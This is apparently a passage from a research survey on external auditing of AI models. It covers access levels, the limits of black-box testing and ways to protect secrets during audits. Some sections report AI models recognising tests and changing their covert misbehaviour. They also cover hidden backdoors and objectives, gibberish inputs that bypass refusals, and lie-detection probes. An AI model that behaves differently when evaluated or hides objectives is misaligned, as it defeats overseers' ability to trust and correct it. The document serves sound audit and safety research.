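Brundage and colleagues also set conditions that apply at any level. Auditors should have enough time and computing power, quick answers to follow-up questions, and a test environment the company cannot watch, so that it cannot train its model to pass the tests. Someone independent should settle disputes over access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse inferences. The financial standards Brundage and colleagues cite for this are milder and do not tell accountants to presume the worst.

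*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three access levels for a narrower task, testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. At Access Level 1, evaluators can query several versions of the model (including helpful-only ones), read its chain of thought and switch off its filters. They also learn which sensitive topics the training data cover and how the safeguards work. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, a breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports.

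Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. They propose at least 20 working days at the first two levels and more at the third, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An evaluator with a week can make little use of a thousand pages of test reports. More of one type of access cannot always replace another. An evaluator with the whole training data set may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) that she would be more likely to find by examining the model's internals. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods, which use those internals, on a closed commercial model.

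The two scales do not match. Brundage and colleagues include logits at their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues include them only from the second. More importantly, an evaluator could have the fullest access that Charnock and colleagues propose to one model and never learn that the company was running a riskier one internally. Brundage and colleagues designed their higher levels to catch this, so those levels include access to logs, computing records and staff from across the company.

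Researchers also disagree about who should have the deepest access. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive and the possible harm severe. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests, and that private firms do most black-box tests and audits of governance and security. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors white-box access too, partly because private firms can pay specialists more and grow faster than government agencies.

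## The argument that an AI audit needs inside access

These proposals take it for granted that an auditor should see more than a model's outputs. AI companies have not always agreed. In 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google told lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and in January 2024 they published the first full argument for the opposite view. Other researchers have since extended the argument and tested parts of it. It has four premises:

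1. An audit's conclusion can be no stronger than its evidence.
2. A model's outputs alone leave some of its important properties undecided.
3. The auditee can shape what the auditor sees.
4. Some facts that the auditor needs exist only inside the company.

If the premises hold, an auditor needs inside access, not just outputs, to support some of the conclusions readers want. Inside access can mean access to a model's internals, but also to data, documents, logs or staff.

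When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues feared that this limited access would become the norm and then be written into regulation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations.

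### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

Few people would dispute the first premise, and financial auditors already work under rules that enforce it. But the premise doesn't require more access, because an auditor can narrow her conclusion instead. If she has sent a chatbot 3,000 questions in English, she can limit her report to those questions, and a school in Ohio may find it useful. A company that wants to keep auditors out could satisfy the premise by asking for a narrow conclusion.

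Casper and colleagues partly accept this. One of their two main conclusions is that auditors should disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the result. But auditors often claim more in their reports than their evidence supports. ORCAA's evidence about HireVue supported a finding about written procedures, yet ORCAA concluded in its report that the software worked as advertised.

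An auditor cannot always narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. If a government asks whether a company could keep a dangerous model under control, the auditor cannot answer with a report on 3,000 English questions and has to obtain better evidence or decline to give a conclusion.

### What outputs leave undecided

An auditor who tests a model on random inputs and sees no failures learns only that failures are probably rare. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% for a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, so an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

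According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), if a model fails 0.1% of the time, an auditor needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The number of tests rises in proportion as failures become rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million questions, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

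Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. He considers two models that behave identically except that one does worse under some condition, such as snow. The condition occurs with probability ε in tests and δ in real use, and L is how much worse that model does when it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. He proves that any method of estimating risk from m random tests will be wrong by an average of at least δL(1 − ε)ᵐ/4 for at least one of the two models.

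Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on 20% of real trips, and the bad car always fails in snow. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives an average error of at least 4.5 percentage points. The auditor probably has not seen any snow by then, so she cannot tell a car that fails on a fifth of its trips from one that never fails.

These are worst cases, and a competent auditor does not test purely at random. She can think of snow and ask for a winter test. Srivastava extends his proof to auditors who choose each test based on previous results, but only for models whose failures are scattered among the inputs as if at random. A planted backdoor might cause failures like these. Ordinary failures tend to cluster around a topic or a language, so a skilled tester can find them much faster.

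Srivastava's case for white-box access is also weaker than it first appears. His white-box auditor gets both the model's internals and samples from real use, while his black-box auditor gets neither. An auditor with records of real winter trips could count the failures without seeing the internals. The value of the internals also depends on how well the auditor can interpret them. In Srivastava's formula, halving the quality of the tool that reads them quadruples the number of samples she needs.

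Casper and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that inside access lets an auditor use gradients to search for failures systematically instead of relying on luck. This search can uncover inputs that people would be unlikely to try, such as apparent gibberish that makes a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose a hidden fault without the exact input that triggers it.

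Researchers have gained some of the benefits of inside access without having it. They designed attacks using the internals of open models, then found that the same attacks worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can do this only if a sufficiently similar model is open, and learns little if the attack fails.

### Models that recognise tests

Black-box testing also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does in real use, which may be false if the model can recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For every transcript, they asked each model up to five questions chosen to bring out its ability to tell the two apart, and combined the answers into a score.

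They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always ranking the pair correctly gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the cutoff score for calling a transcript a test, but this also means an auditor can't use it to work out how many false alarms she would get at the cutoff she chose.

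The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, so models released since then may do better still. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test, so the results do not show that any of the models behaved differently when tested. To do that, a model would have to consider the question unprompted and then act on the answer.

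Two other papers give reason to doubt that the problem is general. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the format of the prompts from their context and found that the best open model's AUROC was only 0.622. Several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did about as well as guessing, because they had relied heavily on the formatting of standard benchmarks, which a tester can change. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models, in which only five differed by more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests across the settings compared.

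The best evidence that a model's remarks about being tested affect its behaviour comes from an experiment on one model, OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the experiment, which Apollo, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed such remarks from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the experiment supports its case, because a black-box tester could not have edited the model's reasoning and so could not have found out how much the remarks affected its behaviour.

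Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Tools that read the model's activations detected signs of unstated test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%. It is still unclear how often unstated recognition changes a model's behavior, and an auditor could not investigate this from outputs alone.

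### Answers made for the auditor

Volkswagen is the standard example of an auditee that passed tests by recognising them. Software in its diesel cars used signs such as steering wheel position to detect when a car was on a laboratory test bench, then ran the emission controls fully. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Official laboratories tested real cars with good instruments and still passed them for years.

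An AI company could do the same by serving a gentler version of its model to the auditor's account, or it could give a misleading explanation of the real model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues coined the title word of *Fairwashing* (2019) to mean promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. They then searched for a short list of simple rules that a company could present as a summary of how the model worked.

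The best list agreed with the real model in about 91% of cases, but its gap was less than 6 points. An auditor who compared the list with a sample of real decisions would find it mostly accurate, and might conclude that the model was much fairer than it was. The trick was less convincing on criminal records from Florida, where the best list agreed with the model only 75% of the time.

A company can also pass an audit and then deploy a different model that gives the same answers only in the cases the auditor checked. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) studies this tactic. Suppose a bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female loan applicants, and the audited model approves 40% of each group. If the auditor checks 200 decisions in each group, the bank could afterwards approve almost every man and reject almost every woman among the rest. By the paper's formula, the gap in approval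 rates could rise from zero to 80 percentage points. If the auditor checks 900 in each group, the gap could still rise to 10 points.

No real bank would go so far, and a real model is harder to change one applicant at a time. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. More queries reduced that growth further but never removed the problem entirely. An auditor who could compare the file she tested with the one on the bank's live system could detect the swap without further queries.

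The Volkswagen case can also support the opposite view, because outsiders with no access to the company or its software exposed the discrepancy. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University attached portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The following year they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit.

Auditors of AI systems have similar defences. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an auditor keep her own set of cases with known correct answers. For a system that removes harmful posts from a social network, these might include posts that it should clearly allow. If the company alters its answers to seem fair, it will probably get some of these cases wrong. The paper proves that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look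 both fair and honest, so the set has to stay private. Even then, the set only limits how much unfairness the company can hide.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other defences, such as hiding the test questions in a larger set or requiring a cryptographic proof that the company computed its answers correctly. An auditor of a public chatbot can also open an ordinary account under another name and compare the answers, but she cannot do this with a model that has no customers yet.

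These defences can show an auditor that something is wrong, but seldom what it is. The researchers in West Virginia could not say why the cars were so dirty. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted to the software in September 2015, after US regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models for sale. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a similar case in AI, a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation that drew criticism because the site's algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference can have an innocent cause, but outsiders need the company's records to establish whether it does.

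The third premise therefore most strongly supports inside access that lets the auditor choose what to look at and run the model herself. If the company picks the files, copies the logs and chooses which staff are interviewed, it can shape inside evidence too.

### Facts that exist only inside the company

An auditor needs logs, documents or people to learn that a company had an accident with an unreleased model, or that a manager overruled the safety team, because testing cannot reveal such facts. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) makes this point about investigations after an incident. An outside regulator or response team usually starts with only inputs, outputs and what it can observe, and depends on the model's owner for everything else.

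After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Without OpenAI's cooperation, the researchers could not have read the records of what the models did.

Outsiders can sometimes learn about an AI system's faults without inside access, because victims complain, employees talk to journalists, and users post strange answers online. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe real-world behaviour that controlled tests do not produce. A company may know less than its customers about some of its product's faults. A legislature could also require companies to report incidents, which might seem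 to make an auditor's visit unnecessary.

But an incident that harmed nobody outside the company may have no outside witness, and the company's own report may omit something, so someone has to compare the report with the logs. Leaks are also a poor basis for assurance, since a year without them may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody talked.

In practice, outsiders may also misunderstand what they find. Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context about their own training runs than third parties can feasibly acquire. An auditor who finds a sudden jump in a graph may not know whether it reflects a dangerous new ability or a broken sensor. This is a reason to let her question the engineers, which is itself a form of inside access. The fourth premise is the hardest of the four to dispute, but it supports access to records and people more than access to a model's weights.

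### Experiments on how much access helps

In 2025 researchers tested the value of access with an auditing game in which teams with different access looked for a hidden objective in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, while the team limited to an API did not. The result fits the second premise, but it does not show whether the weights, the training data or both mattered. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the outcome.

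Goyal and colleagues varied access in smaller steps. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on examples to answer the audit question. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it was allowed, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the output. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal computation, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

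The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

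The second task was to detect a substituted answer. The auditor asks about one applicant, and the company returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "approve" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to.

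AUROC improved by an average of 0.08 when the probe was given the model's raw score, and by another 0.06 when it was also given the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

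Even with all this, the probe was far from perfect on average, because the company was still supplying the evidence. An auditor who could run the model herself would submit the first applicant and read the true answer, without needing a detector. The experiment also judged each answer separately. An auditor with her own set of known cases, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest, might do better than chance from outputs alone.

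For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and its task was to rank lies above honest replies. The table shows the average AUROC with different amounts of data and access.

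| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore worked slightly better than using 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each layer after the first added at most 0.01 to the AUROC. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and only Mistral kept improving with deeper layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore be too weak for Mistral.

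The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who says he wants to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. For one new kind, where the model picked a wrong answer under similar pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More access or more data sometimes made the results on new lies worse. The probes had probably learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which other lies may not contain.

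Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. The trade-off they measured will not carry over directly to real audits. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. The plotted results show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run. Someone with a better detector might also achieve more with the same access. More importantly, Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs, documents, training data or weights.

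The results support the objection that additional access brings diminishing returns. In lie detection, an auditor who has one hidden layer gains little from access to the rest. But that one layer brought most of the benefit, so diminishing returns do not justify giving auditors no hidden layers. In detecting substituted answers, the returns did not fall steadily, since adding the model's first layer helped after adding the middle one had not. Hidden layers, however many, also cannot replace an incident log.

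### What outsiders found without inside access

Some of the best-known findings about AI came from people with no inside access. For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only the ability to submit photographs and a better test set than the companies had apparently used.

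The news organisation ProPublica had even less access to COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It could not query the software and did not know the formula. Using Florida's public records law, it obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one county and looked up who had later been charged with new crimes. In 2016 it reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

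Both studies examined patterns in outputs, and Goyal and colleagues found that data matters more than access for that kind of question. An auditor with full access to the weights but a test set of mostly white faces might have missed what Buolamwini and Gebru found.

The outside auditors also looked for faults, and one good set of examples is enough to prove that a fault exists. An auditor who gives a company a clean report makes a much larger claim. If *Gender Shades* had found equal error rates, it would not have shown that the software was fair on blurred photographs or on children, or that the companies would notice if a later version got worse. Outsiders' successes also attract attention, while nobody counts the faults they looked for and missed.

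ProPublica's finding also led to a dispute that better access to outputs could not settle. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides' figures could be correct because the two groups had different rearrest rates, and mathematicians later proved that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both standards of fairness when those rates differ. Northpointe's documents might have shown whether the company knew about the difference in errors and why it preferred one standard. But choosing between the standards is a matter of policy, which access to the model's weights would not settle either.

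### When access makes a weak audit look strong

A report that mentions "full white-box access" may impress readers who cannot judge how the auditor used that access. The PwC auditors in Shanghai and Seoul had free access to the factories and still missed serious problems. An AI company could likewise give an evaluator full access for a week and quote her afterwards, even if she had missed serious problems.

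An auditor could overstate what a lie detector can do without being dishonest. Suppose she trains one on a model's internals, gets an AUROC of 0.99, and reports that she can tell when the model lies. Her figure is correct for the lies she tested, but the detector might do no better than chance on others.

Even a lie detector that works can mislead auditors if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and that 10 replies in 10,000 are lies. It will flag 9 lies and 999 honest replies, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. An auditor who counted every alarm as a lie would greatly overstate the problem, but ignoring all the alarms would mean missing the real lies.

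Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about black-box audits, which they think can create unwarranted trust and discourage closer scrutiny. Both complaints are reasonable, since readers can overrate either kind of audit. Inside access makes this danger worse in one respect, because outsiders find it harder to repeat the work. Anyone could have rerun the tests in *Gender Shades*, but readers usually have to take a report based on confidential activations on trust unless a second team gets the same access. Casper and colleagues themselves call white-box access and thorough contextual information necessary for rigour but not sufficient.

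### Which version of the argument survives

An AI audit can be credible without white-box access, so the strongest version of the argument, that none can, is wrong. With enough queries and suitable data, an auditor can measure a fairness gap well, as long as she has good reason to believe the answers come from the model in use. White-box access would add little to that measurement, and she might do better to spend the money on a larger sample.

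The argument holds in a narrower form. An auditor needs inside access when her conclusion depends on something that outputs cannot show, and the kind of access she needs depends on the conclusion. To conclude that a model has no hidden objective, she needs access to its internals and probably its training data, and even then current methods may justify only a cautious answer. To conclude that the company noticed and handled its incidents, she needs access to logs and staff. She does not need the weights for that, and even full access to them would not replace the logs.

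The narrower version also requires more access for reassuring findings than for critical ones. An outsider's proof that a system discriminates is valid even if she was not allowed to see everything. But a company that wants an auditor to tell the public that its system is safe has to let her look wherever evidence of a problem would be, because that conclusion covers everything she might have found.

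## Giving auditors access while protecting secrets

Auditors have to look wherever there might be evidence of a problem, so they will also see things that a company has good reason to keep confidential. Lawyers, statisticians and test laboratories have dealt with this conflict for decades, and AI auditors can borrow most of their methods. Each method makes some evidence harder for the auditor to get or check.

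### The case against wide access

AI companies worry first about trade secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company prepared its training data. Brundage and colleagues note that information may also spread between AI companies that share an auditor. Charnock and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators working in a company's offices may come across secrets unrelated to their task.

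Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards and the company could never get the stolen copy back. Every extra person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them. The NTIA adds that outsiders may learn how a company's controls against misuse work, which would help anyone trying to get around them.

Other secrets belong to users. To check whether a lending system discriminates, for example, an auditor may need personal data about loan applicants. Even if the company is willing to share everything, privacy law restricts access to some data sets, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

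An audit can also expose a company to lawsuits, since the auditor may find wrongdoing and a court may order her to hand over her notes. Auditing takes money and staff time too. Charnock and colleagues accept that hosting evaluators may slow or displace other work, though standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would help.

Raji and colleagues reply that secrecy does not justify refusing an audit, since auditors in other fields already get privileged access. They add that a company need not disclose everything, and that it can replace direct disclosure with mediated access, which lets an auditor test or read something through a controlled channel without taking a copy.

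Secrecy doesn't make audits impossible, but that doesn't settle how much protection is enough. A thief can do far more with a copied model than with a copied ledger, so the risk of losing the weights justifies stricter precautions than financial audits need. That risk rarely justifies refusing an auditor access to the weights, since she can usually run her tests without a copy. Fear of lawsuits is the weakest objection, because accepting it would excuse companies from the audits most likely to find problems.

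### Testing through a set interface

Raji and colleagues' example of mediated access is face recognition testing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs the companies' software on its own computers, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. Raji and colleagues instead describe the companies as running their own models through a custom interface.

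A developer first signs an agreement that lets NIST publish the results under the developer's name. The developer then compiles its source code into a program that computers can run but people can't easily read, and makes the program accept a standard set of commands. It runs the program on some sample images, encrypts the package and sends it to NIST. NIST repeats this run to check that the outputs are identical. It then measures the program's speed, tests it on NIST's own images and publishes the error rates.

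In its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST promises to protect developers' software as proprietary information and not to pass it on without permission. The developers never see most of the test images. Patrick Grother of NIST called this "the gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

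Developers could still gradually adjust their programs to the images if they could submit as often as they liked, so NIST generally accepts one submission every four months. It also forbids the software to contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST has since renamed the tests but kept the submission procedures.

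NIST learns how often a program fails but not why, because it sees neither the source code nor the training data. The agreement also doesn't require the software to be in commercial use, so a developer can submit a better version than the one it sells. Nor does secure access reveal problems that the auditor doesn't test for. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after *Gender Shades*. It then found that programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

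The packages that NIST receives include the trained model. Companies with the most capable AI models would be much more reluctant to hand theirs over, and few auditors have the hardware to run one. These companies usually keep the model on their own computers and let auditors query it through an API instead. This protects the weights well, but the company can then see the auditor's questions and decide which model answers them.

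### Reading rooms in lawsuits

US courts often have to let one company's experts examine another company's secrets. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has a template for such cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, with an optional top level of secrecy for source code. Under the template, an expert may not be a past, present or expected future employee of either side or of a competitor. A company that marks documents as secret without good reason risks a penalty. If the other side objects to a label, the company that applied it has to persuade the judge that it is justified.

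In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.* (2013), the same court approved a typical arrangement for source code. The reviewers had to read the code and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. They could not make electronic copies or bring mobile phones, though Apple promised them a land line.

Courts now use similar rules for AI. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train AI models, and in March 2025 the two sides agreed how the publishers' experts could inspect the data that Microsoft held. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out the steps:

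1. The publishers give five days' notice of a visit and tell Microsoft in advance who will come. Each visitor shows identification and signs a log.
2. The visitors search the data on a secured laptop in a room that Microsoft provides. They may not bring phones, cameras or drives.
3. If they want to use their own search software, they send it to Microsoft a week ahead. Microsoft has to approve it but may not refuse unreasonably.
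4. They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches for a search, but may not copy the data into their notes or encrypt the notes. Microsoft's staff may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
5. To take a passage away, they save it in a special folder. Microsoft then has seven business days to hand it over or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

OpenAI agreed to similar conditions for a group of authors, who could inspect training data at its San Francisco office on a computer without internet access, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). In the *Times* case, the court allowed a review of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025) reports.

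These rules make it hard to carry the data out of the room, but they also slow the work. Microsoft learns which tools the experts use and which passages interest them, which an auditor might not want her auditee to know. The experts can prove that an article is in the data they were given, but they can't tell from the laptop whether Microsoft left any files out. They can at least complain to a judge, whereas a private auditor has nobody to complain to unless her contract names someone.

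### Clean rooms and health records

Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem. Two airlines may want to know how much they would save by merging, but they must not show each other their future fares, because they are still competitors and the deal may fall through. They can put the figures in a clean room, an isolated place or computer system. A "clean team" that has no part in setting fares analyses them there and tells the managers only the total savings.

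Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits. Two members of an audit team might read the details of how a company protects its weights, then tell the rest of the team only whether the protection is adequate. Fewer people would know the secrets, but the other auditors would have to rely on a conclusion they could not check.

Medical researchers use secure research environments to study patients' records without receiving them. In OpenSAFELY, for example, a service for studying records held by family doctors in England, a researcher gets approval for a particular study and writes her analysis using dummy records. The service runs her program on the real records, which stay where they are. Trained staff then check her tables before releasing them, and small numbers that might identify a patient have to be hidden or rounded.

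An AI company could let an auditor analyse users' conversations in the same way. Without reading anyone's messages, she could count how often the model gave medical advice. But she could not browse the conversations and notice something she had not thought to look for, and the rule on small numbers could hide what she most needs to know, such as that three users received instructions for making a poison. A company under audit also has more to gain from hiding a result than the people who run a health data service.

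### Splitting, vetting and redaction

A company can divide an audit among several auditors so that none of them learns everything. One might test the model while another reads the security records. A leak would then do less harm, but the auditors might miss a problem that shows up only when someone combines their evidence. Suppose one auditor knows that a thief stole an engineer's password, and another finds an unexplained training job in the logs for the same week. Each might report only a minor fault. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and to see the findings on security. This makes the auditors less likely to miss such a problem, but one person again knows a great deal.

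Vetting auditors' backgrounds and connections before they get access limits who learns the secrets. A cooling-off period limits where auditors can work next by stopping them from joining a competitor, or the auditee itself, for some time after the audit. Both make it harder to find auditors in a field with few experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. A company could also use vetting to reject an auditor it expects to be tough, so someone independent should do the vetting. Raji and colleagues suggest an oversight board for auditors.

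Redaction, or blacking out secrets in a document, harms an audit most when the company does it before the auditor reads the document. If the company redacts only the finished report, the auditor has still seen all the evidence, and only the report's readers lose information. The FDA does roughly this with new medical devices. It reviews the maker's application in confidence, then publishes a summary and limited data without the confidential parts.

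Charnock and colleagues recommend giving AI companies a narrow right to redact sensitive information from evaluators' reports. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Readers would then have some idea whether a redaction hides a minor detail, such as a server's address, or the main reason for doubting the company's safeguards.

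### Cryptographic audits

In a cryptographic audit, a company proves something about a model without showing anyone the model. It first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but the code will no longer match if the company later changes the weights. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on the committed weights gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about them.

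*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to the training of modern neural networks. In this system, a company commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that it trained the weights on those data. An auditor can then send a program that, for example, searches the data for a copyrighted work. The company runs the program and publishes the result with a proof. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. But the proof cannot rule out tampering with the data before training, and the company has to reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together.

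Proving every step of training for a large language model would take far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves only how the finished model performs on a test. The auditor decides what to measure, such as a difference in performance between two groups, and which results are acceptable. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the company has committed to its weights, so the company can't train the model to do well on them. The company then runs the test and sends the result with a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second.

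The proof covers one measurement of one committed model on the texts the auditor chose. It doesn't cover other texts or how the company trained the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety. The auditor also has to trust that the committed model is the one customers use. To show this, the company would have to produce separate proofs for answers it gives to customers. An auditor could make such proofs more useful by asking a question from an ordinary account, saving the answer, and later demanding a proof that the committed model produced it.

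Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up times for the main parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs, and did not time a complete proof. Each estimate is for one text of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. At 131 seconds each, proving the results of 3,000 tests of this length on the largest model would take one processor about four and a half days.

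Proofs are less practical for bigger models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) described them as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) reported proofs for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they covered only a sample of the model's layers and did not keep the model secret. Such proofs also use a version of the model with rounded numbers. In the second paper's comparison, the rounded and original models agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time, so a proof about the rounded model may not hold exactly for the original.

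A cheaper option is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed record of which model and test it ran. The auditor then has to trust the hardware instead of the mathematics. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

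### How restricted data affect fairness audits

A company can also protect people's privacy by giving the auditor fewer records, removing some details, or replacing real people with invented ones. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how much this harms a simple fairness audit. They used public data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. For each data set they trained a model, one to predict reoffending and the other to predict public health insurance coverage. They then measured how differently each model treated Black and white people. (The second data set grouped Black and Native American people together.)

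Zaccour and colleagues worked out the range of results that an audit with complete data would normally give. They then restricted the data and counted how many results still fell within that range. The table shows the cases in which they created a large gap between the groups by changing people's recorded race.

| What the auditor receives | Reoffending model: results in range | Insurance model: results in range |
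|---|---|---|
| Totals with moderate random noise | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the records | 65% | 64% |
| Records with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% | 5% |
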